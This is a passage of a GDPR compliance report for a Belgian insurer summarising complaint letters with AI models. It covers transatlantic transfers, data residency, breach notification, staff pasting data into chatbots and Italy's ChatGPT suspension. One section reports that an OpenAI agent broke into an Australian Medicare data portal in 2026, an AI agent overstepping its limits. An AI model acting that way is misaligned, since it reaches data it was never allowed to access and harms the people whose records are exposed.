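The insurer's data could be processed in more countries than the insurer expects. OpenAI's cloud suppliers may process data in India, Indonesia, Malaysia and South Africa, among other countries. The sub-processor list doesn't show which country a particular request would go to. Data residency narrows the options, but a customer without it should ask OpenAI where its requests could go.

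### The EU-US Data Privacy Framework

The framework is the third agreement of its kind. The EU's Court of Justice struck down the first two, Safe Harbor in 2015 and Privacy Shield in 2020, because American surveillance practices did not meet EU standards for privacy and redress, as WilmerHale's *European Court of Justice to Review Challenge to EU-U.S. Data Privacy Framework* (2025) recounts. Both cases, known as *Schrems I* and *Schrems II*, began with complaints about Facebook by Max Schrems, an Austrian lawyer who later founded noyb. The second ruling left standard contractual clauses valid but introduced the duty to assess the destination country's law.

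President Biden responded in October 2022 with Executive Order 14086. It limits American signals intelligence to what is necessary and proportionate, and it lets Europeans file complaints. An official in the intelligence services examines the complaint first, and the complainant can then go to a new Data Protection Review Court. The Commission adopted its adequacy decision on 10 July 2023 based on these changes.

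Under the commercial part of the framework, an American company certifies each year to the Department of Commerce that it follows a set of privacy principles, and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can act against it if it doesn't. More than 3,700 organisations were taking part in November 2026 (Duball, 2026, *EU, US officials unmoved by litigation potentially impacting Data Privacy Framework*).

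Microsoft, Google and Amazon Web Services were all certified in 2025. OpenAI and Anthropic include standard contractual clauses in their agreements, so a customer shouldn't assume that either is certified. The Department of Commerce publishes a searchable public list of certified companies. The insurer should search it for the exact legal entity named in its contract and check that the certification is active and covers the type of data it will send, because companies certify separately for information about their own employees. It should save a dated copy of the entry, since a certification can lapse.

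### The Latombe judgment and the appeal

Philippe Latombe, a member of the French parliament, asked the EU's General Court to annul the adequacy decision. The court dismissed the whole action (T-553/23) on 3 September 2025. Clifford Chance's *Transatlantic data transfers where the DPF stands post Latombe* (2025) explains that US protection has to be substantially equivalent to the EU's but need not be identical.

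Two findings mattered most. The EU General Court held that the judges of the Data Protection Review Court were independent enough because of the rules protecting them, even though the US executive had created their court by regulation. It also held that intelligence agencies can collect data in bulk without prior authorisation if a court can review the collection afterwards. The Data Protection Review Court provides this review, according to FKKS's *EU General Court Upholds EU-U.S. Data Privacy Framework*.

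Latombe appealed on 31 October 2025. The notice in the Official Journal of the European Union, *Case C-703/25 P* (2025), lists four grounds. He disputes that the rules for appointing and dismissing the judges make them independent, and he argues that a tribunal must have a proper basis in law, whatever guarantees its founding text contains. He also argues that bulk collection needs approval in advance, and he objects that the president can secretly update the list of purposes for which agencies may collect data in bulk.

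The Court of Justice has not yet ruled on the appeal. Its earlier judgments were stricter than the General Court's, so the appeal is a serious risk. Nash (2025), in *The European Commission's Rejection of Latombe*, called the framework "politically fragile" and vulnerable to shifts in Washington. The General Court assessed American law as it stood when the Commission adopted its decision in 2023, so its judgment does not cover the many developments since.

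### What has changed in American law and oversight

On 29 June 2026, the US Supreme Court ruled in *Trump v. Slaughter* that the president may dismiss FTC commissioners without a specific reason. The European Commission's adequacy decision expressly mentions that the president could remove them only for inefficiency, neglect of duty or malfeasance. As chair of the EDPB, Talus (2026) asked the European Commission in the letter *US Supreme Court judgment Trump v. Slaughter* to assess closely whether the ruling affects the framework.

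noyb considers the framework finished. In *US Supreme Court just blew up EU-US Data Transfers* (2026), it points out that EU treaty law requires independent oversight of data protection and that the adequacy decision relies on the FTC 259 times. It adds that the Data Protection Review Court is part of the executive, and that its independence rests on an order the president can change at any moment.

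The second objection is the more dangerous for companies, but Christakis, Propp and Swire (2026) reject it in *No, Trump v. Slaughter does not undo the EU-US data-transfer redress mechanism*. They read *Slaughter* as stopping Congress from protecting officials against the president, but not as stopping the executive from binding itself. A Department of Justice regulation protects the review court's judges, and under earlier Supreme Court cases the government must follow its own regulations while they are in force. The Supreme Court also expressly left open whether Congress may protect other adjudicators, such as tax judges.

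They had argued for this kind of design in 2022, so they are partly defending their own idea, but their reading of the judgment is convincing. It doesn't resolve noyb's worry about how long the protection will last, because an administration could still remove the judges' protection. The government would have to follow a public procedure to repeal the regulation, whereas a president can revoke an executive order by signing another one.

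noyb has the stronger case on the FTC's independence. Duball reports that the American official in charge of the framework sees no practical impact, because a complaint goes through the company, an independent dispute body and arbitration before it reaches the FTC. That may be true of most complaints, but it doesn't make the FTC independent. A European Commission official said the matter was under "ongoing assessment". Skadden thinks the Commission is unlikely to repeal its decision (*Supreme Court Decision Raises New Questions for EU-US Data Transfers*, 2026). Schrems was drafting a new challenge but had not filed it by mid-November.

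The Commission had counted on the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board to review how the intelligence agencies apply the new safeguards, but that board has also been weakened. President Trump dismissed two of its members without cause, and they are challenging their dismissal in court (James, 2026, *Court Should Protect Independence of Privacy and Civil Liberties Watchdog*).

Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act lets US agencies require American communications and cloud providers to hand over the communications of foreigners abroad. *Establishment Dems Want to Renew Trump's Domestic Spy Powers Before New Congress* (Sledge, 2026) reports that the law expired in June 2026, but that collection under existing court approval can continue until 17 March 2027. Supporters want to renew it through the annual defence bill.

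A Belgian policyholder would gain little from the reform Congress is debating. *The restoration of FISA Section 702 and the warrant dispute* (2026), by the anoni.net community, notes that the proposed warrant requirement would apply only to searches for Americans' communications. It also gives the official estimate of 349,823 targets in 2025, and a policyholder complaining about physiotherapy is very unlikely to be one of them. In its transfer assessment, the insurer should still assume that Section 702 can reach an American model provider, and record that collection continues although the law has expired.

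### If the framework fell

The consequences of an annulment would depend on the reason for it. If the Court of Justice annulled the adequacy decision because the FTC is no longer independent, companies could no longer send data to an American recipient solely because it is certified. They could still use standard contractual clauses, as Christakis and colleagues point out, because these don't depend on the FTC. European authorities supervise the exporter, and people can enforce the clauses themselves.

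If the court instead rejected the surveillance safeguards or the Data Protection Review Court, transfers under the clauses would also be harder to justify. Exporters who use the clauses currently rely on the Commission's finding that these safeguards are sufficient, and that finding would no longer stand. The insurer would still have the clauses in place with OpenAI, but its transfer assessment would lose its main argument.

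In either case, the insurer would need to act at once:

1. Find every recipient that relies only on the framework, including the provider's sub-processors.
2. Have the exporter sign standard contractual clauses with each of them.
3. Obtain a new transfer assessment based on the judgment.
4. Stop sending letters wherever the assessment fails, and use a model that runs in Europe without access from the United States.

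The insurer should not count on a grace period, because the EDPB gave none after *Schrems II*. The Dutch authority later fined Uber €290 million for sending drivers' data to the United States for more than two years without a valid transfer tool. Companies that sign standard contractual clauses can also be fined. In 2023, the Irish authority fined Meta €1.2 billion for transfers under these clauses, because Meta's extra measures did not fix the problems the court had found in American law.

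This preparation costs little compared with an interruption. The insurer already needs a second model tested and ready in case an authority acts against the first, and could choose one that runs in Europe.

### What data residency covers

Providers use the term "data residency" for settings that differ a good deal, and choosing one may not avoid transfers altogether. OpenAI, for example, offers data residency in ten regions. In Europe (the EEA and Switzerland) and the United States, it both stores the customer's content and runs the model in the region. It does the same in the United Arab Emirates for certain models. In the other seven, which include the United Kingdom, Canada and Japan, it stores content locally but may run the model elsewhere and keep content there temporarily.

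On a settings page, it is easy to miss the difference between where data is stored and where the model runs. If the insurer's British subsidiary selected the United Kingdom for its complaints, OpenAI would store saved content there, but the model might process each letter in another country. With zero data retention, OpenAI would store hardly anything, so the setting would have little effect. The European region is much more useful to the Belgian insurer because the model runs there as well. Processing in Switzerland is still a transfer under the GDPR, but an adequacy decision covers it.

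Before a customer can use the European region, OpenAI must approve the customer for zero data retention or another control on its abuse-monitoring logs, and the customer must sign an amendment on retention. Models released since 5 March 2026 cost 10% more there. If the insurer's 40 million tokens a month cost €200, that adds €20, so getting approved will probably be a bigger obstacle than the price. Some options are also unavailable in the region, such as the fast mode for GPT-6 Astra.

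OpenAI lets customers choose the region for a single request by adding "eu" to the address, if the key comes from a project with no fixed region. If an engineer leaves out "eu" in one program, OpenAI may process the letters that program sends anywhere. The insurer should fix the region for the whole project and have its internal gateway refuse any address except the European one.

Even a correctly configured data residency setting doesn't cover all data. OpenAI may send system data, which include account details, usage statistics, billing information and support requests, to other regions. If a programmer pastes a complaint into a support ticket, the complaint may therefore leave Europe. Data sent to third-party tools is subject to those tools' own terms.

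The largest gap is that OpenAI's data residency terms, as it describes them, cover where it stores content and runs the model, but not where the people who can open the content work. Its moderation contractors work in the Philippines, the United States and Canada. A customer can qualify for the European region with controls that still allow OpenAI to keep flagged letters and have people read them. If one of those contractors opened a letter stored in Europe, that would be a transfer. The insurer should choose zero data retention if it can, and ask OpenAI which countries its staff and contractors can access content from.

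For many recent models, Amazon Bedrock spreads requests across several data centres to cope with busy periods, a practice Amazon calls cross-region inference. A customer who calls Bedrock in Frankfurt can choose a European profile, which may send the request to Ireland or Sweden, or a global profile, which may send it to another continent.

| Setting | Where the provider stores content | Where the model may run |
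|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, no region selected | Not fixed | Not fixed |
| OpenAI, Europe | EEA or Switzerland | EEA or Switzerland |
| OpenAI, United Kingdom and six others | The selected country | Another region |
| Bedrock, European profile | The region the customer calls | Several European regions |
| Bedrock, global profile | The region the customer calls | Amazon regions worldwide |

On Bedrock, the choice depends on whether the model's identifier begins with "eu" or "global". The global version of recent Claude models has been about 10% cheaper, so an engineer might switch to it and start sending complaints to Asia. The insurer can block global profiles for its whole Amazon account.

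### Whether American authorities can still demand the data

American law can still reach a letter stored in Frankfurt if an American company controls it. In 2013, American prosecutors obtained a warrant for emails that Microsoft stored in Dublin, and Microsoft fought it up to the Supreme Court. Congress ended the dispute in 2018 with the CLOUD Act, which requires providers subject to American jurisdiction to hand over data in their possession, custody or control, wherever they store it. An American parent that can obtain letters from its Irish subsidiary's servers probably controls those letters under the Act.

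In June 2025, a French Senate inquiry asked Microsoft France's legal director whether he could guarantee that French citizens' data would never go to American authorities without France's agreement. He said he could not, but added that it had never happened.

Under Article 48 of the GDPR, a company can't hand over data solely because a foreign court orders it to. The order must be based on an international agreement, such as a treaty on legal assistance, or the company must find another ground in the GDPR. A provider could therefore receive an American order that it can't obey without breaking European law, and the insurer can't control which law the provider would break.

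American ownership alone doesn't make a provider unlawful to use. The European Data Protection Board (EDPB) accepts that a European company with a foreign parent can process data in the EU without a transfer, provided that nobody outside the EU has access. When deciding whether the processor offers sufficient guarantees, the controller must still consider foreign legal demands for the data, but a transfer occurs only if the processor complies with one.

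American investigators normally need a judge's warrant based on probable cause to obtain the content of messages in a criminal case. European governments have comparable powers to demand data, and since August 2026 EU rules on electronic evidence have let a prosecutor in one member state order a provider in another to produce data, wherever the data are stored. A provider can hand over only what it has. If the insurer uses zero data retention, the provider will usually no longer have the letter when it receives an order a week later, although it may have kept a letter that its classifiers flagged.

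These arguments are persuasive for ordinary complaints. An American prosecutor has little reason to want a letter about a cracked windscreen, and one who did would probably ask the insurer for it. The arguments are weaker for an organisation whose data foreign governments might want, such as a defence ministry or a law firm acting against the American government. Such an organisation should consider a provider without an American parent company, and check whether that provider rents its servers from an American cloud company.

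Customer-held encryption keys protect only stored files, not a letter that the model is processing. Sending less data and keeping none of it is still the strongest protection, and processing it in Europe is a useful addition.

### DeepSeek and transfers to China

China has no adequacy decision, so a company that sends personal data there normally needs standard contractual clauses and a transfer assessment. DeepSeek, whose chatbot became popular worldwide in January 2025, stated in its privacy policy that it stored users' data on servers in China.

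The Italian data protection authority asked the two companies behind the service what data they collected, why, and where they stored it. The companies replied that they did not operate in Italy and that European law did not apply to them. The authority found this reply completely insufficient, since the GDPR also covers foreign companies that offer services to people in the EU. On 30 January 2025, two days after announcing its questions, the authority ordered the companies to stop processing Italian users' data and opened an investigation.

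In May 2025, Berlin's data protection authority asked DeepSeek to meet the requirements for transfers to China, stop the transfers, or withdraw its apps from German app stores. DeepSeek had passed users' data to processors in China without convincing evidence that the data were protected there to an EU standard, and the authority pointed to Chinese authorities' wide powers to access data held by companies. DeepSeek did none of the three things, so on 27 June the authority reported the apps to Apple and Google as illegal content under the EU's Digital Services Act. This left the two companies to decide whether to remove them.

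Both cases concerned DeepSeek's own service for the public, but a business customer of its hosted API would face the same problem more directly. If the insurer sent complaints to DeepSeek's servers, it would be the exporter. It would need DeepSeek to sign the clauses, and would then have to show that they protect the data despite a Chinese law that obliges organisations to support state intelligence work. DeepSeek is a poor candidate for such a contract because it told a regulator that European law didn't apply to it. The insurer should not send personal data to that API.

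DeepSeek also publishes its models' weights for anyone to download. If the insurer runs a downloaded model on its own computers in Belgium, no letters go to DeepSeek or to China, so the objection to transfers does not apply. The weights are numbers and can't send data, but the software that runs them might, so the insurer should use software it trusts and block the machine's internet access. It still has to test the summaries and assess how DeepSeek trained the model, but it needs no contractual clauses for the letters.

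The insurer could also rent a server for the model from a European company, or use a copy that an American cloud company hosts in Europe. With the American company, it would have to ask the same questions about American access as for any other model on that cloud. For Chapter V, who runs the model and where they run it from matter much more than the nationality of its developer.

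## Handling a personal data breach

Article 4(12) of the GDPR defines a personal data breach as a security failure that leads to the destruction, loss or alteration of personal data, or to unauthorised disclosure or access. A breach can happen wherever the model runs. For example, an intruder might copy the provider's abuse-monitoring logs, or an employee might paste a complaint letter into a personal chatbot account.

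An attack that only blocks access to data can also be a breach. The EDPB's *Guidelines 9/2022 on personal data breach notification under GDPR* (2023) contrast a hospital that loses access to patients' records, and may have to cancel operations, with a media company that can't send its newsletter for a few hours. If an attack takes the model offline for an afternoon, the insurer's situation is more like the media company's, because its staff can open the letters themselves.

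Other failures are not breaches. If the model summarises a letter wrongly, the insurer has an accuracy problem rather than a breach, because no security measure has failed. If a programmer forgets to switch off response storage, the provider keeps letters for too long, but no unauthorised person has seen them.

### Who has to tell whom

Articles 33 and 34 create a chain of three duties:

1. The processor tells the controller about the breach without undue delay after becoming aware of it.
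2. The controller tells the data protection authority without undue delay and, where feasible, within 72 hours of becoming aware, unless the breach is unlikely to put people at risk.
3. If the breach is likely to result in a high risk, the controller also tells the people affected without undue delay.

The provider only needs to establish that a breach has occurred before it warns the insurer, which then assesses the risk. The provider has to report the incident to each of its affected customers, even if there are thousands. A contract can authorise the provider to notify the authority on the insurer's behalf, but the insurer remains legally responsible.

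The insurer's report goes to the Belgian authority. It must describe the breach, the approximate numbers of people and records affected, the likely consequences and the countermeasures, and name a contact person. Few companies know all this within 72 hours, so the EDPB (2025), in a summary of the guidelines, advises a company with limited information to send a first report on time and add to it later. A report that arrives after 72 hours must explain the delay.

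To judge the risk, the insurer has to look at what the letters contain and who has them. A short record that could describe many people probably puts nobody at risk. A complaint about a late payment that names the policyholder puts her at risk, because a fraudster could write to her about her actual refund and ask for her bank details. A letter about depression probably creates a high risk, since the insurer can't make it private again once strangers have read it.

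Under Article 34, the insurer need not write to people if encryption makes the stolen data unreadable to the thief, or if the insurer has since acted to remove the high risk. If contacting everyone would take disproportionate effort, it must inform them publicly instead. This could apply to spouses and physiotherapists mentioned in letters, because the insurer often has no address for them.

The insurer must document every breach, including those it doesn't report. Under the guidelines, failing to report a breach and failing to secure the data are separate infringements, so an authority can penalise both.

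### When the 72 hours begin

A controller is aware of a breach once it has a "reasonable degree of certainty" that a security incident has compromised personal data. Before that, it may investigate, for example when a policyholder reports a fake email that quotes her real claim. It must start promptly, and the EDPB expects the preliminary investigation to be brief in all but exceptional cases. An insurer that leaves her report unanswered for two weeks could violate Article 33 even if it was never reasonably certain that a breach had occurred.

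If the breach happens at a processor, the controller is in principle aware of the breach once the processor reports it. The following timeline shows an example in which the provider takes five days to report.

| Date | Event | Legal effect |
|---|---|---|
| Monday 1 March 2027, 22:00 | An intruder copies three days of logs from the provider, including about 4,000 of the insurer's letters | The breach has occurred, but nobody knows |
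| Wednesday 3 March, 10:00 | The provider confirms that the intruder copied customers' prompts | The provider must tell its customers without undue delay |
| Monday 8 March, 10:00 | The provider emails the insurer | The insurer is aware, and its 72 hours begin |
| Tuesday 9 March | The insurer matches the stolen requests to its own records and finds letters about illness | It must tell the authority, and also the policyholders at high risk |
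| Wednesday 10 March | The insurer sends the authority a first report and writes to those policyholders | It has met both duties |
| Thursday 11 March, 10:00 | The 72 hours end | A first report after this needs an explanation |

The insurer has met its deadline, although its policyholders learn of the theft nine days after it happened. The provider's five-day delay is much harder to defend, because it had confirmed the breach on Wednesday and could have sent a short warning that day, with details to follow. The delay would be easier to understand if the provider spent it finding out whose prompts the intruder had copied, but it could still have warned every customer that might be affected.

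The insurer's 72 hours can also start before the provider contacts it. Suppose a journalist sends the insurer three of its policyholders' letters at 10:00 on Friday 5 March. The insurer then has clear evidence of a breach, even if it doesn't know where the letters came from. Its 72 hours could run out at 10:00 on Monday, just as the provider's email arrives.

The insurer should therefore give the provider a contact address that someone reads at weekends, and decide in advance who assesses the risk and who signs the report. The impact assessment is a useful starting point, but it was written before the breach and won't show which letters the intruder took, so the insurer still has to assess the breach itself.

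### What providers promise

OpenAI promises in its data processing agreement to notify the customer "without undue delay" after becoming aware of a breach and to give reasonable assistance, but it does not commit to a number of hours. Anthropic's page about Covered Models refers customers to their own agreements and Anthropic's data processing agreement for the rules on breach notices, so the insurer has to look there for a deadline.

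OpenAI's wording repeats the GDPR and adds little for the customer. The EDPB's Guidelines 07/2020 recommend that the contract set a specific deadline for reporting a breach, such as a number of hours, and name a contact point. With a 24-hour limit, the provider in the example would have had to notify the customer by Thursday 4 March, four days earlier than it did. A large customer should ask for such a limit. A small customer probably won't get one, but it can make sure that the contact details in its account are correct.

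OpenAI's promise covers security failures at its sub-processors, but its duty to notify starts only when OpenAI itself becomes aware of the failure. A sub-processor that is slow to report a failure can therefore add days before OpenAI has to tell anyone.

### What leaked in 2023 and 2025

On 20 March 2023, a bug in ChatGPT showed some users the titles of other people's conversations. OpenAI traced it to redis-py, an open-source library that its servers used to fetch stored user data. If a server cancelled a request at the wrong moment, the answer stayed in the connection, and the next request could receive that answer, even if the request came from a different user. A change OpenAI made that morning caused many more cancellations than usual.

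The bug may also have exposed payment details of 1.2% of the ChatGPT Plus subscribers who were active during a nine-hour period. These included names, email and billing addresses, and the last four digits and expiry dates of their cards, but not full card numbers. OpenAI took ChatGPT offline on 20 March, the day of the leak, and published a detailed explanation four days later. It said it had contacted the subscribers affected. Italy's data protection authority cited the leak when it suspended ChatGPT at the end of March.

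The second incident involved business customers. OpenAI used an analytics company, Mixpanel, to study how people used the website for its API. On 9 November 2025, Mixpanel discovered that an attacker had got into part of its systems and exported data. Mixpanel told OpenAI that it was investigating, but did not share the affected dataset until 25 November. OpenAI informed the public the next day, said it was notifying the affected organisations and users directly, and stopped using Mixpanel.

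The dataset stolen from Mixpanel contained OpenAI API users' names, email addresses, approximate locations, browser details, and user or organisation IDs. It contained no prompts, answers, passwords or API keys. OpenAI notified its customers quickly once it had the dataset, but they still learned of the theft 17 days after Mixpanel discovered it. Most of that time passed before OpenAI knew whose details were in the data, and a tighter deadline in a customer's contract with OpenAI would not have shortened that part of the delay.

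### Why a leak of account data may fall outside the promise

The insurer's data processing agreement with OpenAI probably did not require OpenAI to report the Mixpanel leak, because its duty to notify covers only data that OpenAI processes on the customer's behalf. If OpenAI collected the engineers' browser details to improve its own website, it was the controller for them, and Mixpanel was its processor.

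OpenAI would then have had the controller's duties itself. It would have had to report the breach to an authority unless a risk was unlikely, and to tell the engineers if the risk was high. Neither duty would have required it to tell their employer. OpenAI therefore did more than it had clearly promised when it also notified organisations, but a customer can't count on this next time.

The insurer has good reason to want notice of leaks of its engineers' account data. A thief who knows an engineer's name, email address and organisation ID can write a convincing fake security warning from OpenAI. If the engineer responds by typing her password into a fake login page, the thief may get into the account and any complaint files stored there. A leak of one employee's data would then have led to a breach involving the insurer's policyholders. The insurer should ask the provider to promise notice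 of account data leaks too, and require a second login factor whether or not the provider agrees.

### The agent in the Medicare portal

In June 2026, an OpenAI agent, a model that carries out tasks on its own, breached a data portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. The government did not learn of the breach until September, as Information Age reported in *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026). This delay of at least two months was much longer than for the ChatGPT bug or the Mixpanel leak. The prime minister called the direct effects minor but the incident "completely unacceptable".

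A similar incident in Europe would expose a gap in the GDPR's notification duties. Article 33(2) requires a processor to notify the controller whose data it handles of a breach. If an agent breaks into an organisation's portal and the organisation has no contract with the agent's developer, the developer is not its processor and Article 33(2) would not require the developer to tell it. The organisation, as controller of the data in the portal, would have to report the breach once it became aware of it. Contracts can't close this gap, because no organisation has one with every company whose software might break into its systems.

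None of these three incidents involved stolen API prompts, so they are poor evidence of how quickly a provider would report such a theft. They do suggest that the first warning can take weeks if the discovery depends on another company, or if the organisation affected is not a customer. An insurer can reduce what there is to steal by using zero data retention. The intruder in the timeline would then have found at most the few letters that the provider had flagged.

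### Staff who paste personal data into chatbots

On 1 December 2026, the Danish data protection authority, Datatilsynet, announced that it would look more closely at personal data that staff enter into publicly available AI tools. According to its *Skærpet fokus på utilsigtet brug af personoplysninger i AI* (2026), public bodies and private companies had reported breaches in which employees uploaded documents or pasted text against internal rules. Some employees had used prohibited tools, while others had entered personal data into approved tools despite rules against it.

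The notice does not include the number of cases, but the broadcaster TV 2 obtained figures through an access request. The authority received at least 77 reports of such breaches between the start of 2024 and October 2026, 49 of them in 2026, according to B.T.'s *Tilsyn ser flere sager om deling af personoplysninger med AI* (2026). That is about five a month in 2026, up from just over one a month in the previous two years. Employees had shared names, national identity numbers and health data. One employee of an after-school club uploaded photos of the children to ChatGPT to make "fun football pictures" for the World Cup.

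The increase may be partly due to better detection or more willingness to report. The true number of incidents is certainly higher, because an employer usually finds out about one only if an employee admits it, a colleague notices or someone checks the logs.

The Dutch municipality of Eindhoven examined 30 days of use in the autumn of 2025 and found that employees had uploaded files containing personal data to public AI websites, including youth care documents and job applicants' CVs. The municipality reported the breach to the Dutch data protection authority in October, blocked the public sites and asked OpenAI to delete the files. It informed the public in December. Staff could still use Microsoft's Copilot within the municipality's own secured environment.

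In March 2025, a contractor for the New South Wales Reconstruction Authority, an Australian state disaster recovery agency, uploaded a spreadsheet of more than 12,000 rows to ChatGPT. It contained names, addresses, contact details and some health information about people who had applied to a housing programme after floods. The agency announced the breach in October, almost seven months later, and estimated that it affected up to 3,000 people. It had seen no evidence that anyone else had obtained the data. Australian law governs that case, but under the GDPR, an agency that knew what was in the spreadsheet could not have waited to report the breach until it had finished counting the people affected.

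If one of the Belgian insurer's employees pastes a complaint into a personal account, the insurer should have the employee delete the chat and record whether the account was set to allow training on it. The insurer should also ask the provider to delete any remaining copies. It then has to assess the risk as it would for any other breach. The EDPB's guidelines let a controller consider how far it can trust a recipient not to read the data and to follow instructions to return them. A chatbot provider poses less risk than a thief, but it takes no instructions from the insurer about a personal account and may train on the text.

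The insurer must record both breaches described here, even if it doesn't have to report them. It may not need to report a letter about a cracked windscreen that was deleted within the hour from an account with training switched off, but it probably does need to report a letter about depression in an account with training switched on.

### Which controls have evidence behind them

The Danish cases are good evidence that written rules are often not enough. Most of the organisations that reported breaches had rules and had tried to make staff aware of them. But the authority heard only from organisations where the rules had failed, so the reports can't show how many employees followed them. Rules may still prevent a lot of careless pasting, and the insurer needs them to discipline anyone who ignores them.

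Kerteminde, a Danish municipality, had limited general access to AI on its computers to one tool and prohibited staff from entering personal data into it, though they could still do so by accident. The Danish data protection authority closed the case without further action but stressed that the municipality needed appropriate measures against accidental use of personal data, including technical ones where necessary, because instructions and prohibitions are generally not enough on their own.

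Logging and spot checks have the most direct support, at least for discovering breaches. Eindhoven found its uploads by checking, and the Danish authority recommends both measures for testing whether other controls work. Neither measure prevents the first upload, and both involve processing employees' data, so the insurer has to tell its staff, keep the logs only as long as it needs them and respect Belgian rules on monitoring employees' online communications. Recording which AI sites people visit and how much they upload is less intrusive than reading every prompt, and would still have drawn attention to a 12,000-row spreadsheet.

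Blocking public chatbots stops their use on the company's computers and network, but an employee can still photograph a letter with his own phone and upload it to one. A ban may encourage this if he has no other way to get a quick summary. An approved tool under a proper contract removes much of the temptation. Combining the two, as Eindhoven did, is sensible, but the argument for it rests mainly on common sense because the published accounts of these cases don't compare staff behaviour before and after a block.

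Software that scans outgoing text for personal data works better for large files than for single letters. Even a detector that misses half of all names will find hundreds in a long spreadsheet and can block the upload. A single letter might contain only one name, which the same detector would miss half the time. Given these limits, the insurer should offer staff an approved summariser, block the public ones, scan uploads, and check a sample of the logs every month.

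### How the Digital Omnibus would change reporting

The Commission's Digital Omnibus proposal would limit mandatory reports to breaches that are likely to result in a high risk and extend the deadline to 96 hours (Taylor Wessing, 2025). According to Cornelißen, the member states kept both changes in the position they agreed in October 2026 but rejected the Commission's plan for a single EU reporting point.

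| | Current law | Commission's proposal | Member states' position |
|---|---|---|---|
| When to tell the authority | Unless a risk is unlikely | If a high risk is likely | If a high risk is likely |
| Deadline after becoming aware | 72 hours | 96 hours | 96 hours |
| Where to report | The data protection authority | One entry point for the whole EU | A national entry point in each member state |

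Under the Commission's plan, the EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, would set up the entry point, and one filing there could satisfy several laws (LexBlog, 2025). One of them is DORA, the EU regulation on IT security in the financial sector, which also covers insurers and requires a first report of a major incident within a day. A single form would save the insurer's staff some duplicate work during an incident. National entry points could do the same for a purely Belgian incident, but a company with separate subsidiaries in five countries might have to report through five of them.

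Under both versions, companies would keep reporting breaches directly to the data protection authority until the new entry point exists. Both also have the EDPB prepare a common template and a list of circumstances in which a breach is likely to create a high risk, according to a June draft, the Council of the EU's *Mandate for negotiations with the European Parliament* (2026). The list would help the insurer if it included cases such as health data in a chatbot.

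The higher threshold has a reasonable justification, since authorities receive many reports about minor mistakes, such as an email sent to the wrong address, and companies spend time writing these reports. The EDPB and the EDPS supported the higher threshold and the longer deadline in their joint opinion of February 2026, although they opposed other parts of the proposal.

The drawback is that authorities would hear much less about moderately serious breaches. If the stolen log contained only named complaints about late payments, the insurer would have to report it today but probably not under the new rule. The same applies to many cases of staff pasting text into chatbots. The Danish authority concluded from a series of reports that internal rules were often insufficient, and under the higher threshold it might have received too few reports to notice the problem. The June draft leaves the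 insurer's duty to document these breaches unchanged, but an authority would have to ask for the records to learn of them.

The longer deadline matters less. In the timeline above, it would give the insurer until Friday 12 March instead of Thursday. The draft does not change the provider's duty to report without undue delay, so the five-day delay before the insurer heard anything could still happen.

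## What regulators have done since Italy suspended ChatGPT

Ten days after the ChatGPT bug of March 2023, Italy's data protection authority, the Garante, ordered OpenAI to stop processing the personal data of people in Italy. OpenAI withdrew ChatGPT from the country and restored it four weeks later with a new privacy notice and an opt-out from training. The Garante fined OpenAI €15 million in 2024, and in 2026 a Rome court annulled the fine without deciding whether the company had broken the law.

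Businesses that used OpenAI's API kept their access during Italy's suspension of ChatGPT because OpenAI switched off only the chatbot. A more broadly worded order could have stopped the API too.

### The emergency order of 30 March 2023

The bug prompted the investigation, but the order rests on four other grounds, which Liguori and Foco (2023), in *The Italian Data Protection Authority orders the temporary limitation of the processing*, summarise:

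- OpenAI gave no privacy information to users or to other people whose data it had collected.
- It had no proper legal basis for collecting personal data to train its models.
- ChatGPT's statements about people did not always match the facts, so the processing was inaccurate.
- It did not check users' ages, although its own terms excluded children under 13.

The Garante concluded that this infringed Articles 5, 6, 8, 13 and 25 of the GDPR. The order took effect as soon as OpenAI received it and gave the company 20 days to report what it had done to comply. Ignoring the order could have brought criminal penalties under Italian law as well as a fine.

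The authority's president signed the order alone, under a rule for cases too urgent to wait for a meeting, and the full board ratified it on 8 April. In a mailing-list discussion with Benedetto (2023), the lawyer Carlo Blengino objected that the order never explained the urgency. His criticism was fair, since ChatGPT had been public for four months and all four problems had existed since its launch. The order still got results, as OpenAI told its customers that it had "disabled ChatGPT for users in Italy", according to Telangana Today's *OpenAI disables ChatGPT for users in Italy* (2023). Within a week, OpenAI's managers were discussing solutions with the authority by video.

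### What an authority can order under Article 58

The Garante used Article 58(2)(f) of the GDPR, which lets an authority limit or ban processing, temporarily or permanently. An authority can combine this power with the other corrective powers in Article 58(2), and it can use them against processors as well as controllers.

| Power | What it could mean for the insurer | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Reprimand | A formal finding that it broke the law | A Belgian chatbot company, 2026 |
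| Order to comply | Rewriting its privacy notice or obtaining consent by a deadline | Italy's conditions for ChatGPT, 2023 |
| Limit or ban | Sending no more complaints to the model | ChatGPT in 2023 and DeepSeek in 2025, both in Italy |
| Order to erase | Deleting summaries and ratings, and telling the provider to delete its copies | The EDPB's Opinion 28/2024 allows for this with training data and even models |
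| Suspend transfers | Sending no letters to the United States | The European Commission's use of Microsoft 365, under the EU institutions' parallel rules |
| Fine | Up to the ceilings in Article 83 | OpenAI, 2024, later annulled |

An authority can also warn a company before any processing starts, or order it to answer an access request or tell people about a breach.

The insurer can budget for a fine and contest it for years, but a ban applies while the lawyers are still reading it.

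### How ChatGPT came back

On 11 April 2023, the Garante offered to suspend the ban if OpenAI met seven conditions by the end of the month, and set two more with other deadlines (*Provvedimento dell'11 aprile 2023*, 2023). OpenAI's responses are in the Garante's *Provvedimento del 2 novembre 2024* (2024), the decision that imposed the fine.

| Condition | Deadline | OpenAI's response |
|---|---|---|
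| Publish a notice explaining the processing, including for people who never used ChatGPT | 30 April | Published a privacy policy and help pages on training |
| Let people object to the use of data about them that came from third parties | 30 April | Offered a form to Europeans |
| Let people correct false statements about them or, if that is technically impossible, have their data erased | 30 April | Accepted requests, but was still researching correction |
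| Show users the notice before they register | 30 April | Added links to the home, login and registration pages |
| Stop relying on contract as the legal basis for training | 30 April | Chose legitimate interests |
| Let users opt out of training on their chats | 30 April | Offered a form |
| Ask users' ages and keep minors out | 30 April | Refused under-13s and asked older minors to confirm parental consent |
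| Plan real age verification | 31 May, for use by 30 September | Engaged an outside company, Yoti |
| Run an information campaign in the Italian media, with content agreed in advance | 15 May | Gave an interview and bought newspaper space without prior agreement |

ChatGPT became available again in Italy on Friday 28 April (Fortune, 2023). By then OpenAI had done most of what the Garante wanted, but it couldn't promise to correct a false statement inside a model. The Garante had anticipated this and agreed to accept erasure instead.

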